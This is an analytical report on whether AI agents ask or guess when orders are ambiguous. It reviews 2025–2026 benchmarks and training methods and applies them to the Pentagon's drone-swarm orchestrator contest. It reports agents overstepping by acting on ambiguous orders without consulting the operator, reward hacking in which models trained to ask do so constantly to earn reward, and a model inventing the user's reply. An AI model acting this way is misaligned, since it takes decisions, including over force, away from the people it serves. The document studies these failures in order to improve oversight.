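But asking three times as often didn't make the agent safer. It overstepped in 32.6% of runs in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode. The extra questions replaced plans and correct actions rather than mistakes. If the truck agent asks more questions but still fires in the same cases as before, the operator gains very little.

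### From the tests to an operator's orders

The tests probably exaggerate how much ordinary gaps in instructions matter. Elfeki and colleagues accepted a gap only if it prevented success and nobody could reasonably guess or look up the answer. They also dropped any task that models could pass more than 5% of the time without asking. This is a sound way to test whether agents ask when they must, but it doesn't measure how often real instructions contain such a gap. In about a quarter of Pu and colleagues' incomplete tasks, the missing detail made no difference.

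The simulated users also answer questions more reliably than people do. In Elfeki and colleagues' test, a question about a missing fact always gets that exact fact in reply. Tao and colleagues prepared a clue for each ambiguity that was certain to resolve it, and they acknowledge that real users are noisier and less predictable. A tired operator may misread the question or answer a different one. The 93.4% success rate after asking is therefore probably higher than it would be with real users. The rates at which models ask are less affected, because they depend mainly on what the model does before anyone replies.

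Test conditions can also reduce how often agents ask questions. Ji and colleagues ran every agent in a fully autonomous mode with confirmations switched off. In ordinary use, coding agents often have more ways to consult the user. By April 2026, Claude Code had a dedicated tool for asking the user, and Codex and Cursor had interactive modes. Elfeki and colleagues argue that agents still seldom use these features at the right moment, and their test supports this, since every agent in it had a tool for asking.

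The age of the models is another limitation.

| Test | Date | Newest models in the main results |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Li, Wu and Chang | March 2026 | GPT5-Coder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Elfeki and colleagues | April 2026 | GPT-5.4-Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| *Knowing but Not Showing* | May 2026 | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
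| Tao and colleagues | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro |
| Liu and colleagues | July 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Ji and colleagues | July 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini, DeepSeek-v4 |

The oldest models, tested in *Knowing but Not Showing*, asked clarifying questions least often, and Ji and colleagues' test included some small, cheap models. None of the seven tests covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the results apply to models from mid-2026 at the latest.

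Newer models won't necessarily ask more. Liu and colleagues compared successive versions and found that Claude models had improved by 13 percentage points at holding back and Gemini models by 22. The GPT-5 series and DeepSeek's models had become better at acting but worse at holding back. Replacing the model in a truck agent with its successor could therefore make the agent guess more often, and the owner would have to test it on ambiguous orders to find out.

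## Whether models can be taught to ask at the right time

An owner whose truck agent guesses too often can change its instructions, have a second model look for ambiguity, or retrain the model. Any of these can make the agent ask more. It is hard to make it ask about ambiguous orders but not clear ones, so the most useful studies measure how often an agent asks about each.

### Telling the model to ask

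Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) compared three instructions on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 1,952 questions about companies' finances. About 16% of the questions are ambiguous, such as one about a company's past losses that doesn't specify the year when the question's table covers two. The last column shows how much the model's answer overlaps with the right one, from 0 to 1.

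| Instruction | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Ask first, then answer | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Choose whether to ask or answer | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |

The first instruction made the model never ask and the second made it always ask, which made its answers much worse. The third let the model decide, and it asked for clarification on clear questions more often than on ambiguous ones. Its answers improved overall, but probably because this prompt also had it reason before answering. It scored only 0.418 on the questions where it asked for clarification.

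Hints can also make models ask too often. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on pictures that hide something the model needs, such as an object behind some blocks. The model can ask the user to move the blocks. When the prompt hinted that this might help, models made 1.9 more requests per task on average, and accuracy rose by 8.3 percentage points to 25.8%, which is no better than choosing at random. In 16% of cases, models kept making requests until the test cut them off.

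De Min and colleagues also tested whether the models that made many requests chose them because they were relevant. They replaced the useful requests on the list of options with irrelevant ones, such as rewinding the video when the picture was a sketch. One model, LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna, picked a request 37% of the time when the requests made sense and 49% of the time when they didn't. A model can therefore ask often just because it seldom picks "I don't know".

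More careful prompts may do better. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (June 2026) has the model separate its confidence in an action from its uncertainty about the request, and reports better clarification than earlier methods on several benchmarks.

### Giving the job to a second agent

An agent that is busy with a task may not stop to consider whether it understood the request. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) split the work between two agents. One explores and edits the code, while the other reads a record of the first agent's work and looks for missing information.

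They tested this on software repairs with incomplete descriptions, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pair solved 69.40% of the tasks, and a single agent that could ask questions solved 61.20%. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article about the research, reports that an agent that couldn't ask solved 54.80%, and one with complete descriptions solved 70.40%. Splitting the work therefore made up for nearly all of the loss caused by the missing information.

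According to the same article, the pair asked questions on 68.8% of tasks, averaging 3.06 questions per task when it asked. It seems to have chosen those tasks well. On the tasks where it asked nothing, it solved 76.92%, almost the same as the 77.56% for the agent that couldn't ask. On the tasks where it did ask, it solved 66%, while the agent that couldn't ask must have solved about 44%.

How often the pair asks depends on the model. With Kimi K2.6, an open model, it asked on 87% of tasks and averaged 8.71 questions. It also solved 69.40% of tasks, but an operator would have to answer far more questions to get the same solve rate.

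Splitting the work also changed when the agents asked questions. The single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late in the task, when it had probably already settled on an approach. The pair asked 41.8% early and 43.4% in the middle.

*CONTRA* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports that both plain instructions and Edwards and Schuster's method often miss necessary questions. CONTRA searches broadly for possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change the program. With the same limit of five questions, it struck the best balance between finding necessary questions and avoiding needless ones on all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests used a different set of coding tasks, so they don't contradict the 69.40%, but they suggest that a second agent won't catch every necessary question. If both agents run on the same model, they may miss the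 same ones.

### Training on examples

The simplest kind of training has the model imitate conversations in which an assistant asks good questions. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) reports that a coding model trained to seek clarification asked questions in 63.61% of cases, and that its rate of good questions was 51.93%, more than double that of the untrained models. The benchmark tests problems that need clarification, so these figures don't show how often the model would ask about clear problems.

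*Curiosity by Design* (2025) uses this kind of training but divides the work between two models. One classifies a coding request as clear or unclear, and the other, trained on examples of questions, writes a question only if the request is unclear.

Training a model on examples of clarifying questions doesn't always teach it when to ask them. Li, Wu and Meng trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,300 conversations that included such questions. Its answer score rose to 0.581, but it asked no questions in the test.

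### Why a reward for asking is easy to exploit

In reinforcement learning, the model tries several responses to the same request, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. If only the final answer earns a reward, a model that never asks questions is unlikely to learn that asking helps. Also rewarding the questions can encourage it to ask, but it may then learn to ask just to earn the reward.

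De Min and colleagues' training experiment shows how this happens. They rewarded each response as follows:

- a correct answer earns 1;
- a useful request to the user earns r;
- anything else earns 0.

If the model has a probability p of answering correctly, answering earns p on average. A useful request earns r, so the model does better by asking whenever p is below r. With r = 0.5, it should ask if it is less than 50% sure, and with r = 0.75, if it is less than 75% sure. With r = 1, asking is never worse than answering, which is equivalent to giving the interruption no weight in the rule that weighs an answer against it.

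Researchers trained two models on about 27,000 examples of sketches and cropped photographs, according to The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find*. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on a set of tutorial videos that it hadn't trained on. In this test, the model starts with an uninformative frame and can ask for a different one.

| Reward for a useful request | Accuracy | Requests per task |
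|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 52.8% | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 55.6% | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 5.4% | 18.6 |

When asking a clarifying question earned the same reward as a correct answer, the model asked almost constantly and rarely answered. After this training, it was less accurate than before.

The 5.4% comes from one model on one kind of task. With the same equal reward, the other model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, improved its average accuracy across all seven kinds of task from 4.5% to 40.7%, with 3.7 requests per task. When r = 1, a model that is certain of the answer earns the same reward for either response, so the result may depend on how it behaved before training, and an owner can't count on getting the better outcome.

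### Rewarding better questions

A more demanding reward scores the content of the question. Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to handle bookings for things like trains, hotels and restaurants with this reward:

reward = format score + question score

The model gets the full format score if it writes its reasoning and then a question, each between the right markers. It can get part of the score with only one of them. For the question score, another model rates the question's relevance, clarity, specificity and other qualities. Neither score depends on whether the booking succeeds.

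Task success still rose from 25.63% to 46.17%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.12 turns to 5.82. Acikgoz and colleagues also tried a simpler method, training the model on pairs of conversations, one in which the assistant asked a question and succeeded, and one in which it didn't ask and failed. That model succeeded 45.73% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. Training on examples of what happens when an assistant doesn't ask may matter more than the details of the reward.

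The reward also has no penalty for needless questions, and a response without a question can't earn the full format score. Acikgoz and colleagues warn that in other settings this could lead to overly long or repetitive questions. The model's questions did grow longer during training. They see this as a sign that the questions became richer, but questions would also grow longer if the judge gave long ones higher scores regardless of quality.

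Deng and colleagues' method, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), rewards a question by how much the exchange raises the probability of the user's true goal. A model could exploit this reward too, by asking a very helpful simulated user "Can you tell me more?" and getting every detail in reply. They therefore trained with a strict simulated user, who reveals information only in response to a specific and relevant question.

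One study trained a small separate model to ask the questions, using customer-service tasks from a shop, and tested it on new shop tasks and on airline tasks. An agent built on Qwen3-8B carried out the tasks.

| Model that asks the questions | Shop tasks solved | Airline tasks solved | Average times it stepped in per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
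| Trained with a judge of question quality | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained with information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The two trained models did equally well on the shop tasks, but only the one trained with information gain improved on the airline tasks. With just 50 airline tasks, the gap between 8.0% and 17.3% is only about five tasks per run. The gap is still a reason for caution about SpeakRL, which also relies on a judge and was not tested in a new domain.

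The gains look small partly because this agent was weak. Even when given the user's full intentions, it solved only 18% of the tasks on average, compared with 17.8% with the trained questioner and 15.4% with neither. Asking questions therefore recovered nearly all of the performance lost to missing information, and most of the remaining failures had other causes.

### Separate rewards for when and how to ask

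Li, Wu and Meng's method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the score for the final answer, one for asking a useful question and one for asking at the right time.

The first reward, counterfactual information gain, works as follows.

1. The model asks a question, and GPT-4o, playing the user, replies.
2. A frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, calculates the log-probability of the right answer given the conversation so far.
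3. The copy repeats the calculation with the user's reply removed.
4. The program subtracts the second result from the first, limits the difference to between −0.5 and 2, and multiplies it by 0.3. This is the reward for that question.

In the example about past losses, the user answers "Which period are you asking about?" with "as of December 31, 2019", which identifies the right figure in the table. If that answer raises the log-probability of the figure from −2.0 to −0.5 (invented numbers), the reward for the question is 0.45. "Could you provide more context?" only leads the user to repeat the request, so its reward would be about zero.

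The copy has to stay frozen so that the standard for grading questions doesn't shift as the model learns. When Li, Wu and Meng used the changing model instead, it asked for clarification on only 23.3% of ambiguous questions, and its answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

This first reward can't teach a model that never asks, because there is no question to score. The second reward still works in that case, because it compares what the model did with a label that marks each request as ambiguous or clear.

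| Request | Model asked | Model didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Let q be the probability that a request is ambiguous. On this reward alone, asking earns 0.6q − 0.3 on average and not asking earns −0.3q. Asking is better only when q is above one third, so the model gains nothing by asking about everything.

Li, Wu and Meng then removed each reward in turn. All four versions were also rewarded for the final answer.

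| Rewards in use | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Useful question only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Right time only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The first reward made the model's questions more useful, and the second made it ask much more often. Without the second reward, the model also had more trouble asking properly, sometimes writing a question and then making up the user's answer.

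If 16 of every 100 questions are ambiguous, a model trained with the full method asks for clarification on about 14 of those and about 22 of the 84 clear ones, so most of its requests are still unnecessary. The same training worked better on Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones, or about 13 necessary requests and three needless ones per 100 questions in the same mix. These figures come from single training runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

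### Whether the gains carry over

Some of the learned behaviour carries over to new tasks. De Min and colleagues' models improved on kinds of picture they hadn't trained on, and Deng and colleagues' questioner, trained on shop tasks, also worked on airline tasks. The evidence for CIGAsk is less clear, because Li, Wu and Meng retrained it for each of their three main datasets. On two sets of general-knowledge questions it hadn't seen, it asked for clarification on only 5.6% and 9.4% of the questions, but these rates don't show whether it chose the right ones.

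SpeakRL drew its training and test data from the same part of one collection of dialogues, so its increase to 46.17% is weak evidence of how it would perform on other tasks.

Less is known about how these agents would do with real people, because De Min, Acikgoz, Deng, Li and their colleagues all used software to simulate the user. Li, Wu and Meng tested the effect of an unreliable simulator by replacing GPT-4o with a much smaller model. In a check of eight cases, only one of its replies matched what the user was supposed to mean. When asked which expense the user wanted, for example, it named the wrong one. With this simulator, the agent asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous questions, and its answer score fell to 0.677. Bad replies make good questions look useless, so training an agent on a tired operator's hurried answers could teach it to stop asking.

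It is also unclear how much training helps the strongest models. The models that learned to ask in these four studies had at most nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Deng and colleagues paired their trained questioner with larger agents, and average success across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most, from 33.3% to 39.7%, but it reached 39.6% when an ordinary untrained model asked the questions. In that case, training reduced interruptions to the user from 2.7 to 0.7 per task but hardly changed how many tasks succeeded.

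The four training studies used pictures, bookings, customer service, and questions about text and tables. None used military orders, so they offer no direct evidence about an agent that controls a weapon.

High-stakes orders would also be harder to train on. CIGAsk's main dataset has 15,087 training questions, of which about 2,400 are ambiguous. If an army collected 2,400 ambiguous orders and one in a hundred involved firing, it would have 24 examples of the most important kind. It could invent more, but an officer who always takes "stop" to mean "block" would label the truck order as clear, and training would then penalise the agent for asking about it.

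Like KnowNo's error rate, CIGAsk's reward doesn't depend on how much harm a wrong guess would do, so the penalty for failing to ask a needed question is 0.3 whether the request is about parking or shooting. Raising the penalty for requests about shooting wouldn't fix this by itself, because the method divides the scores for each request by their spread. The penalty would outweigh answer quality within a request about shooting, but that request would count for little more than one about parking. The owner would have to train the model on dangerous cases more often or change the method.

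Even on its own test, the trained model failed to ask for clarification on 12.7% of ambiguous questions. A truck agent with the same failure rate would act on about one in eight ambiguous orders without checking what the operator meant.

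## Who resolves the ambiguity in a weapon's mission

The Pentagon has offered companies up to $100 million to build an "orchestrator", software that turns an order in plain English into tasks for a group of uncrewed aircraft, boats or ground vehicles. If an operator told an orchestrator to "stop the truck at the north crossing", something or somebody would have to choose among the order's six readings before any vehicle acted.

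### The Orchestrator challenge

The contest opened on 13 January 2026, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). The unit, a Pentagon office in Silicon Valley, launched the contest with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which continues an earlier programme to buy drones in bulk.

Most drones now need at least one trained operator each, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). With an orchestrator, one person without special training could direct a whole group by speaking, typing or touching a control. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then head of the warfare group, wanted people to command as they already do, by stating effects, limits, timing and priorities. He added that the human must always understand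 what the system is doing and why.

The contest's sample order "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" is clear to anyone who knows the formation, but some of the others leave a lot unspecified. One is for vehicles to hold position and wait for further instructions "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", without defining a threat or specifying whether the vehicles should then report, follow or attack it. In *Team Players*, Strachan quotes a third order, "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure." If the vessel's radar reaches 25 kilometres, the drones can't do both. A unit's standing rules might fill these gaps, but only if somebody has given them to the software.

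Companies compete in rounds called sprints, and those that fail a round drop out. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes five phases, which begin with software and move on to real-world testing. Later phases include finding targets and eventually attacking them.

The contest was meant to last six months. On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the programme and would publish the results when the challenge ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Until then, outsiders can't tell whether any entry asks about an unclear order.

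The judging could discourage questions. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators tested entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload. Every question adds to that workload, while a silent guess adds to it only if it goes wrong. But the evaluators also considered whether operators could understand what their vehicles were doing, and silent guesses make that harder. Breaking Defense describes the technical problem as adapting a plan without "freezing up" and asking the human for new instructions, but this is the reporter's description, not a contest requirement.

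The result could affect many kinds of vehicle. Max Strasiser, who spoke for the programme in November, is also chief operating officer of Project Agincourt, the team setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent reports that he answers directly to the defence secretary. If the new command adopts one orchestrator for all its drones, they will all handle unclear orders the same way.

### When translating an order means choosing its meaning

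Two of OpenAI's partners included its open model, which a company can run on its own computers, in bids that the Pentagon selected for its drone swarm contest. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition*, a Bloomberg story that relies on unnamed sources, reports that the model would translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions but would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have any authority over targets. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's involvement would be cursory.

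A graphic in one of the bids puts OpenAI's software in a section called "Orchestrator", between the human operator and the machine. In the same bid, Applied Intuition provides the interface and some of the digital commands, Sierra Nevada Corporation integrates the parts, and Noda AI provides the software that controls the drones.

For one of the Pentagon's examples, "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", translating and deciding are easy to separate. (A USV is an uncrewed boat.) The commander has decided where the boats should go, and the model only has to put his decision into a form they can use. The truck order is different. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software controlling the vehicles accepts commands with two fields:

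- action: block, disable or destroy;
- target: the number of one vehicle.

Because "stop" isn't one of the three actions and "the truck" isn't a number, the model settles what the order means when it fills in those fields. If it writes "disable" and the number of the white truck, the next program receives an exact command with no sign that the order was ambiguous. That program can then choose a vehicle, plan a route and aim at the engine without error, even though the model had no authority to pick the target.

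The restriction on OpenAI's model still helps. A translator with no access to the cameras can't search for targets, and other software can reject its commands. If the list of actions contained only movements, misreading "stop" couldn't destroy a truck, but that protection would end once somebody added weapons to the list. The contest's later phases include attacks, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's model would take part in them, because the company hadn't decided how far to proceed. According to The Decoder, SpaceX and xAI are working together across the whole project.

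Some defence officials want to limit generative AI to translation and keep it from controlling the drones' behaviour. Several people familiar with the contest told Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times story, that they worried about AI translating speech into operational decisions without a human in the loop. Limiting the model to translation doesn't address that worry, because translating an unclear order is itself an operational decision.

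A better format would let the model leave the choice open. The action field could accept "unclear: block, disable or destroy", and the next program could stop until a person picked one. This would work only when the model detected the ambiguity. Strachan warns that language models tend to fill gaps and make assumptions, and the tests on coding and search agents support this.

The operator could also clarify part of his order by pointing. The orchestrator should accept touch as well as speech, so he could tap the green truck on a screen and say "Stop that one." In a Pentagon experiment on 8 January, a person designated the targets and left the details to software, which coordinated four drones in an attack on three simulated tanks. Pointing shows which truck the operator means, but "stop" could still mean block, disable or destroy.

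A fixed phrase for attack orders could remove the ambiguity in the verb. Strachan begins with an invented scene in which an officer sends underwater drones to "interrogate and report" on an intruder. When he wants them to attack, he says "strike", names the contact and gives an authorisation code. Under that convention, "stop" could not release a weapon, however it was interpreted. But operators would have to learn the phrases, and the contest is meant to let them speak as they normally do. An army could compromise by requiring fixed phrases for orders to use force and accepting plain English for everything else.

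### Who settles the truck order

The person or program that settles the meaning depends on what happens after the operator speaks.

| What happens | Who settles the meaning |
|---|---|
| The system asks and the operator answers | The operator, usually from options that the model wrote |
| The model notices no ambiguity, or ignores it | The model |
| The system's settings or training keep it from asking | The model picks the reading, but the people who tuned the system decided that nobody would check it |
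| The system asks and no answer comes | Whoever wrote the fallback |

People can therefore influence what an order means months before anyone gives it. In the earlier example with 19 calibration cases and an accepted error rate of 15%, the truck agent asked which truck to block because its scores for the white truck (0.55) and the green truck (0.33) were both above the cut-off of 0.28.

Now suppose that operators complain during trials that the agent asks too many questions, and an engineer raises the accepted error rate to 25%. The threshold moves from the 17th smallest calibration score to the 15th. If the 15th score is 0.60, the cut-off rises to 0.40. When the same order arrives and the model gives the same scores, the agent now blocks the white truck without asking. The engineer has never seen the crossing and has no opinion about the trucks, but his change is the reason the agent didn't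 consult the operator.

The officer who labels the calibration cases has the same kind of influence as the researcher who designs a reward for asking. Companies in the contest will work alongside operators, so they could collect good cases by recording many people's orders and what each speaker meant. They are expected to start testing within ten days of selection, but that leaves enough time, since labelling KnowNo's cases took only hours.

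Someone also has to decide what happens when a question gets no reply. Under the contest's guidance, the orchestrator must work with an intermittent connection and may eventually have to run without cloud access. Its settings might tell it to hold if no reply arrives in 60 seconds, or to carry out the highest-ranked option. Under the second setting, an unanswered question only delays the model's guess by a minute, and whoever wrote the rule has decided that the system will act on that guess.

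The guidance calls for realistic displays of communications and autonomous behaviour, "preventing false assumptions of control", as Breaking Defense quotes it. An operator has a false assumption of control if he thinks the vehicle is waiting for him while it is counting down to act. To correct it, the screen would have to show both the state of the link and the fallback, for example "No reply by 10:15: block the white truck."

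### How a menu shapes the answer

Even when the system asks, the model's wording limits the operator's choices. "Which truck should I disable, the white one or the green one?" offers only two of the six readings. An operator who wanted the green truck blocked might reply "the green one" because he is thinking about the colour. The log would then show that he ordered the green truck disabled.

A menu can also suggest something the operator hadn't considered. If he meant a roadblock and the list includes "destroy", he might choose it under stress. The question would then have changed his order instead of revealing what he meant. He may have good reasons to change his mind, but the model's choice of options would still have contributed to the decision to fire.

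KnowNo's "not listed" option reduces one of these problems, and for a weapon, code could also add a "do nothing" option. Neither option helps an operator who doesn't notice that the list omits what he meant.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether lists of this kind help people. Their main experiment had 450 paid participants, and each did one of three tasks:

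- name the object in a photograph that appeared for 0.22 seconds;
- identify the emotion in a comment from the website Reddit;
- choose the category of a name in a sentence from Wikipedia.

For each task, 50 people got no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set, which was longer when the model was less certain. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that both contained the right answer about equally often, and the screen showed this rate. Participants could still see all the possible answers, so they could reject the list.

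People with conformal sets were the most accurate in all three tasks. When identifying emotions, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who saw three answers. Across the tasks, their advantage was 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations over people with three answers, a medium effect, and 0.8 to 1.0 over people without help. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Cresswell and colleagues attribute the advantage to the sets' smaller average size and to large sets serving as a warning. The sets made people clearly faster only in the task with names, perhaps because reading a list also takes time.

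Participants seldom chose an answer outside the list. With conformal sets, they chose from the list 92 to 99% of the time, about as often as it contained the right answer. With three-answer lists, they relied on the list slightly more than its accuracy justified. On the photographs, for example, they chose from it 97% of the time, although the screen showed that it contained the right answer 94% of the time.

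People may not pick the right answer even when it is on the list. In the emotion task, participants chose from the conformal set 92% of the time but were right only 59.1% of the time, so at least about a third of their answers were wrong choices from the set. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people don't make this mistake. A weak model can also make people less accurate. On objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people who saw its sets tended to do worse than people who saw none.

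The sets helped most when they contained a single answer. A KnowNo agent would act on such a set without showing it to the operator.

None of this measures how an operator would behave in combat. The participants were members of the public with no time limit, and they saw the right answer after each trial, so they could learn how far to trust the list. An operator might never learn that he picked the wrong option. The participants had to work out a fact about a picture or text, whereas the operator knows at least roughly what he meant, which should make him harder to mislead. But he would see only the options on the menu, while the participants always saw every possible answer.

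So the trial is good evidence that accurate lists help people classify things, and some evidence that people stay within them. It would be a guess to conclude that an operator would accept a menu that leaves out what he meant. Cresswell and colleagues also mention an earlier proposal to let experts choose only from the prediction set. That restriction would be dangerous for the truck order whatever the operator's habits, because he couldn't ask for the green truck if the model had left it out.

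### Responsibility for a reading the operator never saw

Suppose the operator wants the green truck blocked, but the system disables the white one by shooting at its engine, and a bullet kills the driver. The operator never saw the word "disable" or learned that the system had detected a white truck. People disagree about whether he is responsible for the shot.

One view is that the officer who gave the order and his commander are responsible. The Australian military doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues quote distinguishes what a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) from what he does (decide and lead). On this view, a commander remains responsible even if a machine makes one of the decisions. The officer chose to use the system, and he said "stop" when he could have said "block". If ignorance were an excuse, officers would have a reason to give vague orders and avoid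 looking at the screen.

Critics reply that it is unfair to blame the operator for something he could not have known or prevented. Soldiers in his unit would have understood "stop" as a roadblock, and the system gave him no sign that it would act on a different meaning. Blaming him also takes attention away from the engineer who raised the threshold and the company that tested only clear orders. They could have prevented the death, and unless they change something, the next operator will have the same problem.

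US policy is compatible with both views. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) notes that the policy on lethal autonomous weapons requires human judgment over drones but not necessarily direct human control. The operator can't have judged the system's interpretation of the order if he never saw it. Officials may have exercised judgment earlier, when they approved the tests and settings under Directive 3000.09, but they were judging how the system handles orders in general, not whether it should shoot at this truck.

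The disagreement narrows if answering for an outcome is separate from taking the blame for it. The operator can have a duty to report what he ordered, and his commander can have a duty to investigate, help the driver's family and take the system out of use, even if neither did anything wrong. Blame would then depend on what each person knew or should have found out. An operator whose instructors warned him that the system sometimes reads "stop" as "disable" deserves more of it than one who heard that the system always asks. (This is a moral argument, and a court might divide the blame differently.)

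Commanders therefore owe their operators an accurate account of how the system handles unclear orders. Before a mission, they should find out how often it guesses, what it does when nobody replies, and who can change its settings. They should also give words like "stop" a fixed meaning where they can, and use the system only in places and for tasks that its tests covered.

Developers should give him the facts he needs for this, including the error rate they chose, who labelled the calibration cases, and which orders the system misread in testing. They should also repeat the tests whenever they update the model.

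A long chain of suppliers makes these duties easier to avoid. In the bid with OpenAI's model, an order would pass through products from four companies. If the white truck's driver died, each company might be able to show that its own part worked as specified. The Pentagon could prevent this with a contract that makes one company responsible for the meaning of commands at every step, from the operator's words to the vehicle's action.

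One of Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI would provide only its open model and perhaps help with installation. If a contractor runs the model on its own computers, OpenAI may never see which orders the model misreads. The company's spokesperson said it would make sure any use of its tools was consistent with its usage policies. But a policy on permitted uses doesn't help much when the model makes a mistake during a permitted use, such as translating "stop" into "disable".

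### What each safeguard would reveal

The experiments that suggest how to stop agents from guessing silently took place in kitchens, software projects and search engines. None tested safeguards on an armed vehicle, so a safeguard's value there has to be inferred from what it would show people and when.

A back-brief before launch would be more reliable if it were generated from the actual command instead of restated separately by the model. Ordinary software could use the command's fields to fill in a standard sentence, such as "Vehicle 2 will fire at the engine of the white truck." The operator would see the action while he could still change it, but he would not see the interpretations that the system had rejected.

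The system could also display its assumptions during the mission, but it would miss any that the model hadn't identified as assumptions. Software could catch some of these by highlighting every part of a command that the operator didn't supply. He said "stop", "truck" and "north crossing", so it would highlight "disable" and the number of the white truck. This check is crude and would highlight "block" as well. If nearly every order produced highlights, operators would probably stop looking at them, so a designer might use the check only for the target and the use of force.

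Recording the rejected readings would help investigators after a mistake. They could see whether the system considered the green truck and rejected it, in which case it may need a different threshold, or never considered it and has to get better at identifying alternatives. AI Spectrum India, a secondary source, reports that the contest requires detailed logs for oversight and review, but any such logs may contain only the commands that the system issued.

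The model's description of what it rejected would be weak evidence, because it could list alternatives that played no part in its choice. Running the translation ten times and saving every result would give a better record. If seven runs produced "disable the white truck" and three produced "block the green truck", the log would show that the order's meaning was in doubt. Staff could review these logs each week, find the words that often produce different commands, and settle their meaning before the next mission. If all ten runs made the same mistake, though, the log would wrongly suggest that the order was clear.

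Testing with deliberately ambiguous orders could reveal shared mistakes like this before the system goes into use. The writer of each test order should record its intended meaning before the system receives it, and the tests should include orders with the same wording but different meanings from different writers. Every ambiguous order also needs a clear version, as in Liu and colleagues' paired tasks. Evaluators should write new orders for each sprint and keep them secret so companies can't train their systems on them.

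How a test is scored matters as much as which orders it includes. Suppose that 20 of 100 test orders have two likely readings. One system never asks and guesses right on half of those 20, so it carries out 90 orders correctly. Another asks about all 20 and about ten clear orders, and gets all 100 right after 30 questions. Evaluators who combine success and the operator's workload into one score could easily prefer the first system, despite its ten wrong actions. They should report wrong actions separately, with another figure for those that involved force.

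Such a test can estimate an upper limit on the rate of silent guesses. If a system makes no silent guesses about force in 300 ambiguous orders, its true rate is probably below 1%, with 95% confidence, as long as later orders resemble those in the test.

The owner can also set a different help rate for each kind of action. He might accept wrong readings in 15% of orders about parking and 3% of those about blocking, and have the system ask before it fires unless a commander has given permission in advance. A commander or military lawyer could see from these numbers how the owner weighs the possible harm, but the operator could learn nothing from them about a particular order.

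The system can't determine what kind of order "stop the truck" is, but it has access to the model's top-ranked action. The owner can therefore group the calibration cases by that action and calculate a threshold for each group. If the model ranks "disable" first for the truck order, the system uses the threshold from past orders where "disable" ranked first. The statistical guarantee then holds within each group, as long as new orders resemble the old ones.

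The errors can still fall mostly on orders the system doesn't ask about, as in the earlier 21% worst case, and this matters more when the orders involve force. Suppose the owner accepts a 1% error rate in the group where the model's first choice is to fire, and the system asks about 90% of those orders. All the errors could fall in the remaining 10%, so as many as one in ten of the shots it fires without asking could be wrong.
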